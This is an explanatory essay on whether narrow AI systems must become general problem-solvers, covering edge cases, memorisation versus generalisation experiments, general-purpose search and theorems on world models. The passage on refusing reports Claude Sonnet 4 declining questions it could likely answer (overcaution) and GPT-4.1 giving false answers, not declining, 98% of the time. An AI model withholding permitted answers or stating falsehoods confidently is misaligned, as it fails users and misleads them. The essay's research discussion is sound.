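# Do narrow AI systems become general problem-solvers? The argument from edge cases and instrumental subgoals

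## What is being claimed, and what would count as general problem-solving?

Most deployed AI systems do one job. A chess engine picks chess moves, a fraud detector scores card payments, and a protein model predicts how a chain of amino acids will fold. Researchers call such systems narrow and contrast them with artificial general intelligence (AGI). *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) notes that most histories credit Ben Goertzel with popularising the term AGI around 2002.

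Some people who write about the dangers of AI think a system built for one domain can only get so good while it stays narrow. To improve past some point, it has to cope with people, situations nobody planned for, and the limits of its own reasoning. They argue that anything that can cope with all of these already has general intelligence.

In this argument, a narrow system is an AI system built and trained for one domain, such as chess, driving or protein structure. General problem-solving is the ability to solve problems in many domains, including ones the system was not trained for. That last requirement matters most, because a system made of fifty separate expert programs would cover many domains but couldn't solve problems in a fifty-first.

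Published definitions are similar, though some are more demanding. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. "Any" is too strong if it means solving every problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that an unrestricted class of tasks includes undecidable ones, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. If the class is restricted, generality becomes relative to the tasks chosen, so a useful test has to name the outside problems in advance.

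A system could also be general without matching people, since it could be mediocre at everything, but the survey that Yampolskiy (2015) wrote with Kaj Sotala, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describes AGI as performing at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Whether general intelligence is a single mechanism is also disputed, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* denies that it is.

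### The argument

1. A capable system in a real domain meets edge cases: rare situations inside the domain that its usual methods do not cover.
2. Handling them takes reasoning about people, about novel situations or about the system's own reasoning.
3. The machinery that does this reasoning also works outside the domain.
4. So the system contains general intelligence.

The word "real" in step 1 matters. The rules of chess settle in advance everything that can happen on the board, but no rulebook does that for a hospital. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes the same distinction between closed and open worlds, and holds that a system can be superhuman in a closed world while remaining very brittle in an open one.

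Suppose a hospital has a system that schedules its operating theatres, beds and nurses. It was trained on ten years of the hospital's rotas and admissions, and on an ordinary day it schedules better than the managers who used to do the job.

One week the nurses vote to strike. The many absences in the records came from nurses falling ill one at a time, but a strike empties whole wards at once. The schedule also affects the size of the strike, because more nurses may walk out if the hospital cancels everyone's leave to cover the gap. A good schedule now depends on what the nurses want and how they will react to the hospital's next move.

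A month later the river floods the ground floor. The lifts stop, so patients who cannot walk are stuck on whatever floor they are on. The sterile instruments are in the basement. Each of these facts is ordinary, but they never occurred together in the training data, so the system has to work out what follows from the combination.

The flood also takes out half of the hospital's computers, which cuts the scheduler's time from three hours a night to ten minutes. It can no longer search as widely, so it has to reason about its own reasoning by deciding which parts of the schedule to spend the ten minutes on, which to leave as they were yesterday, and when more searching would change nothing.

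Step 3 generalises from these abilities. If the system can work out how nurses will react to cancelled leave, the same mechanism should be somewhat useful for predicting how tenants will react to a rent rise. On this view, a model of people that worked only for nurses in rota disputes would be a poor model even of nurses. Similarly, if the system can think through a flood it has never seen, it can presumably think through a fire or a bank run.

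However, all three emergencies have simpler solutions. A manager can type in the expected absences for each ward. The program can treat the flood as a list of closed rooms, a constraint it already handles whenever a theatre shuts for cleaning. And a search program can keep the best schedule it has found so far and return it when time runs out, without judging its own reasoning. The results would be worse than a very good general planner could manage, perhaps much worse in the strike. But then step 2 holds only relative to some standard of performance, and anyone who says that a "capable enough" system must be general needs to specify how capable that is.

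### Who has argued this

The argument seems to have no standard statement. The version above is a composite, and its oldest parts come from the 1980s, when the leading AI programs were expert systems, collections of hand-written rules that captured a specialist's knowledge.

John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) is the closest early source. It complains that expert systems were brittle: they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually gave no sign of having reached their limits. McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis and scored about as well as experts doing the task in the same way. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals or death. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks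 of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that.

McCarthy's list of what a better MYCIN would need already covers much of step 2. The program might need to represent that a patient will refuse a foul-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him it is necessary, or that Dr Smith knows about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine.

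Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, responded to the complaint by proposing a huge database of everyday knowledge. They argued that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on more and more general knowledge when their expertise runs out. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, turned this into a "Breadth Hypothesis", which holds that intelligent performance often requires falling back on general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant field. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar faulty circuit may think of leaks in water pipes, or simply hit it.

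None of these authors claimed what the modern argument claims. McCarthy told his audience that the need for common sense "is not a truism", since MYCIN and the chess programs of the day did useful things without it. He said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense when using MYCIN, and that it was unclear whether the program needed any of its own. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that many real tasks were narrow enough for a program to reach competence with 50 to 1,000 rules, and that doubling the number of rules would take it much of the way to handling almost all the rare cases. This comes close to denying step 2 for those tasks. They also conceded that they had less hard evidence for breadth than for the value of specialised knowledge. They wanted to add general *knowledge*, and a program can store the fact that water flows downhill without being able to learn a new trade.

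Support for steps 3 and 4 comes from more recent writing on AI risk. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that any agent in the physical world operates in a world too large to fit in its mind. It relies on simplified models, and because it cannot know in advance what kind of model the next problem will require, it must be able to model anything. Ruthenis concludes that generality is all-or-nothing, but adds that a general component could sit inside a mostly specialised system, with little computing power and little influence on what the system does, which is why the word in step 4 is "contains". But the premise is about agents that must navigate the world at large. It is not obvious that it applies to a protein model, or even to the hospital scheduler, as long as people decide what information the scheduler receives and what happens to its output.

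### AI-complete tasks

The older idea of AI-completeness involves the same inference from a single task to intelligence as a whole. FOLDOC's *AI-complete* (1995), an entry in a computing dictionary, applies the term to problems whose solution presupposes building a human-level intelligence, or "in other words, just too hard". According to LessWrong's *ai complete*, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-completeness. A problem in the class NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all.

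NP-completeness is a strong claim because every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem. AI-completeness mostly lacks such a translation, though we can imagine one for some tasks. Anything that could pass for an expert in unlimited typed conversation would have to answer questions on any subject, because the other party could ask about any of them. But a program that can only output the names of a thousand kinds of object can't be used to answer a question about tax law. Researchers have tried to formalise AI-completeness, but according to LessWrong, people mostly use the term to convey that a problem is hard.

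The argument has a poor record as a forecast. People once counted human-level image recognition as AI-complete, but by the time of *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), programs did it better than people and there was still no sign of AGI. Stuart Armstrong similarly argues in *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence* that AI scientists of earlier decades would have thought winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* required general intelligence, yet IBM's Watson won and plainly had none. A defender of the argument can answer that a quiz and a set of photographs are closed worlds. That may be right, but people had not drawn that distinction when they made the forecasts.

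### What "narrow" can mean

A system can be narrow in its goal, its training data or its range of actions, and it can be narrow in one of these ways but broad in another. A scheduler built from a large language model has very broad training data, which includes text about strikes and floods, but its goal is one hospital's timetable and its only action is to print it. The imagined chess robot that acquires many subgoals in pursuit of a win has a narrow goal and a very broad range of actions. A system trained only on ten years of rotas could control every door, lift and bank account in the building.

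A system's goal can also be the broad part. The comments on Armstrong's *Another type of intelligence explosion* include an argument about an imagined drug-designing AI. One reader objected that a truly narrow system would have a goal like designing a protein that binds to a given molecule, and that a system that reasons about the health of a whole population is no longer narrow. The reply was that such a system might need only biochemistry, epidemiology and some crude measure of "health". Both descriptions seem fair, which suggests that "narrow" means little unless we specify which part of the system is narrow.

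Training data matters most for testing the argument. If the data already covers much of human knowledge, the system's broad ability is unsurprising and may have nothing to do with edge cases. The most informative cases are systems that were trained on only one domain and turned out to be good at something else.

### Necessity, training pressure and replacement

People who say that narrow AI becomes general may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

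They may mean that generality is necessary, so that any narrow system that is capable enough must be general. A single system would refute this if it outperformed the best people throughout an open domain, including edge cases, but showed no ability to solve problems anywhere else. The problem is again "capable enough", because unless the defender fixes the bar beforehand, they can say that any counterexample fell just short of it. The faint general component that Ruthenis describes makes refutation harder still, since it might not affect behaviour and someone would have to find it inside the system. No number of examples could confirm the claim either. That would take a proof, or at least a long record of narrow systems that stalled at the same level and got past it only by becoming general.

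A weaker claim is that training pressure tends to produce general abilities in systems trained for one domain, even if it need not. A few counterexamples would not refute this. To test it, researchers could train systems on one domain and test them at intervals on unrelated problems. If scores on the unrelated problems rose along with scores in the training domain, and the training data did not contain those problems, that would confirm the claim. If those scores stayed flat across several domains, that would count heavily against it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats capability and narrowness as independent and criticises work on scaling for interpreting a rise in capability as a fall in narrowness. But it defines narrowness in an unusual way, counting a system as narrow if people must re-prompt or retrain it whenever its circumstances change in a way that matters. By that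 standard, even most of the large models behind today's chatbots are narrow.

The remaining possibility is replacement, in which owners switch off a narrow system and use a general one, without the narrow system itself changing. A record of hospitals, carmakers and laboratories doing this would confirm the claim, provided the general systems did the work themselves and did not just pass it to specialised programs. The claim fails if specialised systems remain in use where performance matters most. Some researchers are arguing for that outcome. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* proposes societies of domain-specific superintelligences that would together approach the breadth people expect of AGI, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls specialisation a necessity and the claim of generality a pitfall.

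### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

Several plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe rely on narrow tools staying narrow. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He would still allow narrow systems, even superhuman ones, such as a model that only folds proteins. In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre similarly proposes blocking the development of uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI as tools. He thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to do nearly any discrete, well-defined task better than a person.

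If generality is necessary, such plans undermine themselves, because a good enough tool would be the kind of system they prohibit. If training only pushes tools toward generality, the tools can stay, but somebody has to keep testing them for skills they are not supposed to have. Armstrong worried that a system brilliant in one field could pick up modest abilities in others without alarming anyone, because it would still look stupid by human standards. If general systems instead replace narrow tools, the tools themselves are no problem, but the ban would have to hold indefinitely against every buyer who finds a general system cheaper or better.

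Yampolskiy's own case for narrow tools depends on testers being able to anticipate edge cases. He says that testers of a flight-scheduling program can check for specific, predictable mistakes, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive. Anyone persuaded by step 1 will doubt that testers could ever list all such mistakes for a hospital.

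## Why would rare situations push a specialised system towards general reasoning?

The training-pressure reading needs a reason why practice in one domain would build abilities that also work outside it. The usual proposal is that a system can respond to a situation either by recalling a stored response or by working one out, and if a domain contains too many kinds of situation to store, training should favour working out responses. The strength of this pressure depends on how many kinds there are and how often the rare ones occur.

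### How much the rare cases add up to

Imagine a domain with a million kinds of situation, ranked from commonest to rarest. In a heavy-tailed version, the k-th commonest kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the tenth kind is a tenth as common as the first. In a light-tailed version, the frequency is proportional to 1/k², and the tenth kind is a hundredth as common. A system that handles only the commonest kinds would cover the following share of what it meets:

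| Kinds handled | Heavy tail (1/k) | Light tail (1/k²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 866,000 | 99% | over 99.99% |

In the heavy-tailed domain, handling ten times as many kinds adds only about 16 percentage points of coverage. Getting from 84% to 99% takes another 766,000 kinds, which is too many to write rules for one at a time. In the light-tailed domain, a hundred rules would be enough for most purposes. When Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a modest number of rules to be enough for many real tasks, they were in effect assuming that those tasks have light tails.

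The two domains also differ in how often they produce new kinds of situation. After a million random encounters in the heavy-tailed domain, about 15% of further encounters would still be of kinds that had never come up before. In the light-tailed domain, the figure would be under 0.1%. A situation that never arises in training can't shape the system, so rare situations push it towards general reasoning only if training keeps supplying odd cases, each different enough from the last that remembering the last one is little help.

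Some real distributions have heavy tails. English word frequencies roughly follow the 1/k pattern, known as Zipf's law, and facts on the web have a similar distribution. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 language models on factual questions of varying obscurity. Among models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A heavy tail would produce a steady gain of this kind, though the match with the 16 points above is a coincidence, since Li's figure depends on the mix of questions.

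The tail of hospital emergencies is harder to describe, because its shape depends on how finely we divide them. We can count floods as one kind of situation, or as thousands if we separate out cases such as a flood with the lifts out and the sterile instruments in the basement. Coverage also counts every encounter equally, though one flood may matter more to a hospital than a year of routine days. That is a good reason to want a system that can handle floods, but it creates training pressure only if the designers put floods in the training data or penalise failures on them more heavily.

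### Storing answers or working them out

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued that a procedure for finding answers can be shorter than the answers themselves. Their example is a system that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. It could store every turn, but a program that finds a path through any maze might be shorter. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a system that can solve all mazes after seeing only one.

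They also offer a toy model of how variety affects the choice. Suppose a domain contains N situations, each of which needs its own response, and training has a fixed budget of P bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate responses. Training can spend the budget on tuning responses in advance, which spreads it over all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) of the budget on building a system that does x bits of problem-solving for itself whenever a situation arises. Each situation then gets a total of

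(P − f(x))/N + x

and training picks the x that makes this largest. To see what N does, take P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². With two situations, tuning alone gives each one 500 bits and the best mixture gives 500.5, so there is almost no reason to build a problem-solver. With 40 situations, tuning alone gives 25 bits, and the best mixture, at x = 20, gives 35.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". For edge cases, the most important is that all N situations count equally. In a light-tailed domain, training could put nearly all its tuning into the hundred most common situations and lose very little. They also say that if a system has to answer quickly, training will favour responses computed in advance over general reasoning.

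Experiments on neural networks have found a switch from memorising to generalising. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, models memorised until they reached their capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns. Large language models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text for one such model took up around seven terabytes.

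In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on small prediction problems. Each problem had a hidden rule, and the network saw up to 16 worked examples before predicting the next answer. The researchers varied the number of rules used in training. Networks trained on only a few dozen rules treated every new problem as if it used one of those rules. Beyond a threshold between 16,000 and 33,000 rules, more training made the networks better at rules they had never seen.

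Whether a network memorises or learns a general rule depends on more than storage space. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network could memorise the processes and identify which one produced the sequence, or it could check what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, a rule that works for any such process. The networks memorised when there were fewer than about 94 processes. With more, they found the general rule, but for sets of up to an estimated 7,000 processes they eventually went back to memorising if training continued.

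The threshold at 94 seems to depend on which of the two methods the network learns faster. When Gibson and colleagues gave the network the identity of each process, which made memorising easier, the threshold rose tenfold. Capacity probably explains the upper limit, beyond which the network can no longer store the processes reliably. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes part of the result from Raventós and colleagues. It reports that networks kept moving closer to the memorised solution even past the threshold, and suggests that very long training might bring them back to it.

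The shape of the tail also matters in these experiments. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) varied how unevenly the classes in the training data were distributed. When all classes were equally common, the model learned to use the examples in its context and memorised nothing. As the distribution became more skewed, the model got better at recalling the most common classes and worse at handling new ones. When the frequency of the k-th most common class was roughly proportional to 1/k, the model did well at both recalling common classes and handling new ones. It did not memorise the rare classes under any of the distributions.

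These results support the idea that variety leads networks to learn reusable procedures. But each procedure is general only within its domain. A network that can continue any sequence of a certain type still can't do anything else, so the experiments provide no evidence for step 3 of the argument, the claim that the machinery also works outside the domain.

Compression also requires the cases to have something in common. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that language models' capability per parameter, as measured by common benchmarks, doubles about every three months. Li found no such trend for obscure facts. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones stored no more of these facts for their size than older ones, within the margin of error. A model can't work out the year a particular bridge opened by reasoning, so it has to store it. Some of a hospital's rare cases are like this,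 such as a lift door that jams in cold weather or a surgeon who is allergic to latex. A long tail of such cases requires more storage. The flood is different because its consequences follow from facts the system could already have, so reasoning would help.

A narrow skill can also be easier to learn as part of a wider set. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to judge whether 16 particular bits contained an odd number of ones. None of the 40 networks trained only on this task learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each using four of the same bits, 27 out of 40 learned it. This gives builders a reason to broaden a specialised system's training, but the easier tasks here were components of the target skill. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out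 that self-driving cars don't need to train on a large body of text.

### General-purpose search

The procedures in these experiments are far too simple to reschedule a flooded hospital. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that training in a varied environment should produce something more powerful, general-purpose search, which takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. Search is only one part of general problem-solving, which also requires a system to gather information, build models and carry out its plans.

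Wentworth's example is finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. There are far too many possible routes to list them all and compare them. A standard algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star") instead solves smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to various places along the way. To decide which partial route to extend next, it adds the road distance so far to the straight-line distance that remains. With rough real distances, the scores look like this:

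- Sacramento: 385 + 625 = 1,010 miles
- San Francisco: 380 + 680 = 1,060 miles
- Phoenix: 375 + 1,115 = 1,490 miles

The algorithm extends the Sacramento route first and eventually finds a route of about 1,140 miles to Seattle. It never has to examine the roads out of Phoenix, because even a straight road from there would make the trip longer.

The algorithm is retargetable, meaning it works just as well if we replace Seattle with Denver as the goal. This allows recursion, because getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is itself a route-finding problem that the algorithm can solve by running again with Sacramento as the goal. It can also save the best route from Sacramento to Portland and reuse it on any later trip that passes through both.

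The straight-line estimate comes from ignoring the constraint that cars have to stay on roads. Wentworth thinks dropping constraints is a general way to produce heuristics, or rules of thumb that narrow a search. Someone planning a shopping trip can ignore everything except their calendar, find a free hour, and then bring back the other constraints, such as getting the frozen food home before it melts. These heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. If operating theatres are a hospital's scarcest resource, a planner should probably schedule them first whether it is trying to reduce waiting times or costs.

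Even a narrow system whose final goal never changes has to solve many different subproblems. One search procedure that accepts any subproblem as a goal takes up less room than a separate procedure for each. Wentworth expects training to favour the single procedure if the environment is varied enough and the network can represent that procedure.

In a comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis added that the world also pushes agents towards general reasoning, because they often face situations for which they could not have memorised responses, and failure can be fatal. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission. The argument seems most persuasive for animals, since those that fail leave fewer descendants. By contrast, a hospital scheduler that fails in a flood keeps the same parameters until someone retrains or replaces it.

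How general a system is also depends on how wide the "wide class" of goals is. A* can find a route between any two points on any map, but it can't start on a legal dispute until somebody represents the dispute as a map. In an open domain, finding that representation may take most of the effort. A scheduler could have excellent retargetable search over rotas and theatre bookings and still be narrow.

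### Might training settle for heuristics?

Shortly before Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that there is little reason to expect the usual training method for neural networks to produce search. Short programs can be very slow. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. A neural network has a fixed amount of time and memory, so using them for search leaves less for computing a better direct response. Vendrov thought training might instead produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", with search more likely in domains that offer few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.

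*Searching for Search* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, gives another reason for doubt about transformers. Information passes through a transformer's layers once, in one direction, for each piece of output. If a search uses the same subroutine five times in that pass, the network has to learn the subroutine separately in five places, so the search loses much of the advantage of being compact.

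Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly about what counts as search. Vendrov counted a process as search only if it evaluated a number of candidates before choosing one. Wentworth replied that this is a wildly inefficient way to search, and that people mostly think about constraints, subproblems and analogies instead. He argued that the tricks that make this efficient are general. On this view, Vendrov's objection that search is inefficient applies mainly to brute-force search.

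Vendrov found much of this convincing and said the post made it seem substantially more likely that trained networks contain algorithms like A*. But Vendrov still thought that recursion favoured search only in recurrent networks, which reuse the same parameters at each step, and still rejected the compression argument. If training favoured compact solutions, Vendrov argued, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice people managed about a factor of two before performance dropped sharply.

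Both objections look weaker now. Language models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, running the same parameters again at every step with the earlier steps as input. As for size, Li notes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks. This improvement came from better training methods, though, not from shrinking a finished model. It shows that much smaller networks can have the same skills, but not that training selects for the smallest one. Researchers have also found planning inside some game-playing networks, which fits Vendrov's exception for mazes.

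Still, a large collection of heuristics can handle many cases. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models did arithmetic with what its subtitle calls "a bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, raises the likelihood of answers that fit the digit pattern 005 or lie between 4 and 6. Arithmetic should be close to an ideal case for the compression argument, because the exact procedure is short and covers endless different sums. If training produced heuristics instead of that procedure for arithmetic, it could easily do the same for hospital rotas.

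### Handling edge cases without general reasoning

A system doesn't always have to work out the right response to an edge case. It may be enough to stop, refuse the task, stay within a domain where such cases don't arise, or call a person.

Stopping works if doing nothing is safe. A warehouse robot can cut its motors when something unexpected blocks its path, but an autopilot can't do the same at 10,000 metres. The hospital scheduler is in between. It could reissue yesterday's schedule during the flood, which would be better than nothing for a few hours but increasingly dangerous after that.

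To refuse, a system has to detect that a question is beyond its abilities. Li's results suggest that developers can train systems to do this. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to answer the more obscure questions correctly, it gave a false answer rather than declining 98% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 did so 3 to 4% of the time. But a system that refuses can also withhold correct answers. On one tier of questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, and Sonnet 4 scored about 21 points lower overall. Li thinks Sonnet 4 may well have been able to answer many of the questions it declined.

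Restricting the domain reduces the number of rare situations a system has to handle. A train on a closed track meets far fewer kinds of situation than a car does, and a hospital could use its scheduler only for planned operations and leave emergencies to the staff. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a version of this as a safety measure, in which developers build many separate services for restricted tasks instead of one general system. The drawback is that the system no longer does the hardest part of the job.

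Calling a person is the most flexible option. The program doesn't need general intelligence because the person supplies it, as the physician did for MYCIN. Operators of driverless cars use remote staff similarly. A defender of the necessity reading can reply that a "capable enough" system must cope without help. That standard is coherent, but it is stricter than many buyers would insist on.

How well this works again depends on the tail. In the light-tailed domain above, a system that handles the 100 most common kinds would need a person about once in every 165 encounters. In the heavy-tailed domain, a system that handles the 100,000 most common kinds would still need one in every six, and its owner would have automated much less than the technology had seemed to allow. Requests for help may also come all at once. A regional flood would leave every hospital's scheduler needing help on the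 same morning, when the people who could give it are busiest.

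## What do the theorems about world models prove?

The experiments so far bear on training pressure, but the necessity reading needs a proof, which nobody seems to have found. The closest results are theorems about world models. A world model is information inside a system that predicts how its environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people apply it to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions, can count as containing a world model. Most of the theorems concern world models that are implicit in a policy.

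### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which keep something steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, or have the same structure. If that were true in the ordinary sense of the words, a scheduler that kept a hospital running through every emergency would have to contain a model of the hospital.

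The proof shows much less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under several strong assumptions, the proof shows only that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation. Conant and Ashby then count this policy as the model. But the policy could be to do the same thing in *every* situation. For example, a flood barrier welded shut keeps a basement dry whatever the river does, so it counts as a model of the river by this definition.

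Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that such models are necessary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their replacement theorem is about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully, and it does not determine what mechanism the agent contains.

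### Coping with changed conditions

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more substantial result about what a system must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after a distribution shift, which is a change from the conditions it was trained in. Their result is close to the edge-case argument, since a flood or a strike is such a shift.

They measure performance by regret, the gap between a system's average result and the best average any policy could achieve. The shifts they consider are local interventions, each of which changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others. For example, an intervention can fix a patient's temperature at 39 degrees, add one degree to it, or hide it from the system. A shift can also be a mixture of interventions, each occurring with a set probability. The system receives a description of the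 shift but cannot retrain.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, so the doctor's old rules about symptoms no longer work. The doctor can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing what happens. To do well straight away, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. Richens and Everitt argue that any medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

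According to the theorem, if a system has low regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The model shows which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. If the system has zero regret, the reconstruction is exact except in some finely tuned environments. If it has a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to the regret, and the weakest causal links may be missing.

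The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Here is a simplified example. A system has to decide whether to give the patients on a ward an antibiotic, which gains 3 points for each patient with an infection and loses 1 point for each patient without one. The best policy is to treat them if more than a quarter are infected. A tester who doesn't know the infection rate, p, can look up what the system would do if a fraction q of the patients were certain to have the infection and the rest stayed as they were. If the system starts treating at q = 1/6, then

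1/6 + (5/6)p = 1/4

and p must be 0.1.

Other interventions test whether a system has learned what causes what. A system that had learned only that fevers and infections go together would make mistakes on a ward where broken heating had raised everyone's temperature. A system that copes with that ward, and with every other altered ward, must have a policy that reflects that infections cause fevers and not the reverse. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition by working backwards from the goal. To keep results good through every disturbance, a system has to take account of whatever directly affects the results, then of whatever affects those things, and so on.

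The original proof assumes that the system's decisions do not change the environment. This assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a rota, which affects how tired the nurses are next week. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the assumption and also demonstrates its method in environments with several agents.

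### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the system picks an action. The transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The system can see the whole state, the probabilities never change, and the system can get from any state to any other.

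A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching state A and then state B, or a choice between several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the system falls short of the best policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 50% of the time and δ is 0.04, the system has to achieve it at least 48% of the time.

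A tester can recover P from the policy by setting goals that work like bets. Suppose an action in state A leads to state B 30% of the time. The system must try the action 50 times, and its first move commits it to one of two outcomes: reaching B at most k times, or more than k times. A perfect system bets on "more than k" when k is 14 or lower and on "at most k" when k is 15 or higher. The tester varies k, finds where the bet switches, and estimates P as 15/50 without watching any of the attempts.

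If the system's failure rate is at most δ for every goal of depth up to n, this kind of estimate is accurate to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For n = 51 and δ = 0.04, the error for an event with P = 0.5 is at most about 0.10. With goals a hundred times as deep, this bound falls to about 0.01. So if a system reliably completes long sequences of steps, its policy must contain accurate information about the environment, however its builders designed or trained it.

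Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records of random exploration could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee about it. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

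*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version that requires only low *average* regret over the tests and allows policies that choose at random. A system must still get the clear cases right most of the time, but it can get close ones wrong more often. With a regret of 0.04, it can bet at most 4.5% of the time against an event that has a 90% chance of happening, but up to 22% of the time against one that has a 55% chance.

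Simpler goals are also enough. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses goals that offer a choice between an event happening several times in a row and failing to happen several times in a row. For an event with probability P = 0.3, a perfect system chooses three failures in a row (34%) over one success (30%), but one success over four failures in a row (24%). Those two choices already place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

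### Rare events

The bound is weakest for rare events, which matter most to the edge-case argument. With n = 51 and δ = 0.04 again, the estimated probability of an event with P = 0.001 can be off by up to 0.0065, six and a half times the probability itself. A system whose policy treated the event as impossible would be off by only 0.001, which is within the bound. To bring the bound down to the size of the probability, the system would have to master goals about 2,080 steps deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect system may not have to learn some low-probability transitions.

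This follows from the definition of the failure rate. If a task has 40 steps, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of an emergency, fewer than 4% of attempts will include one. A system that failed in every emergency, but never otherwise, could still meet the standard.

We can learn even less about rare events from yes-or-no bets. Betting against a flood is the right choice whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, so we can't tell from the bet which it is. Nayebi proved that a tester can't in general recover the probabilities from such bets, but can do so by having the system choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds. More broadly, Nayebi's results show only that a system must make the distinctions its tasks test. A hospital that wants its scheduler to understand floods has to include floods in the tests.

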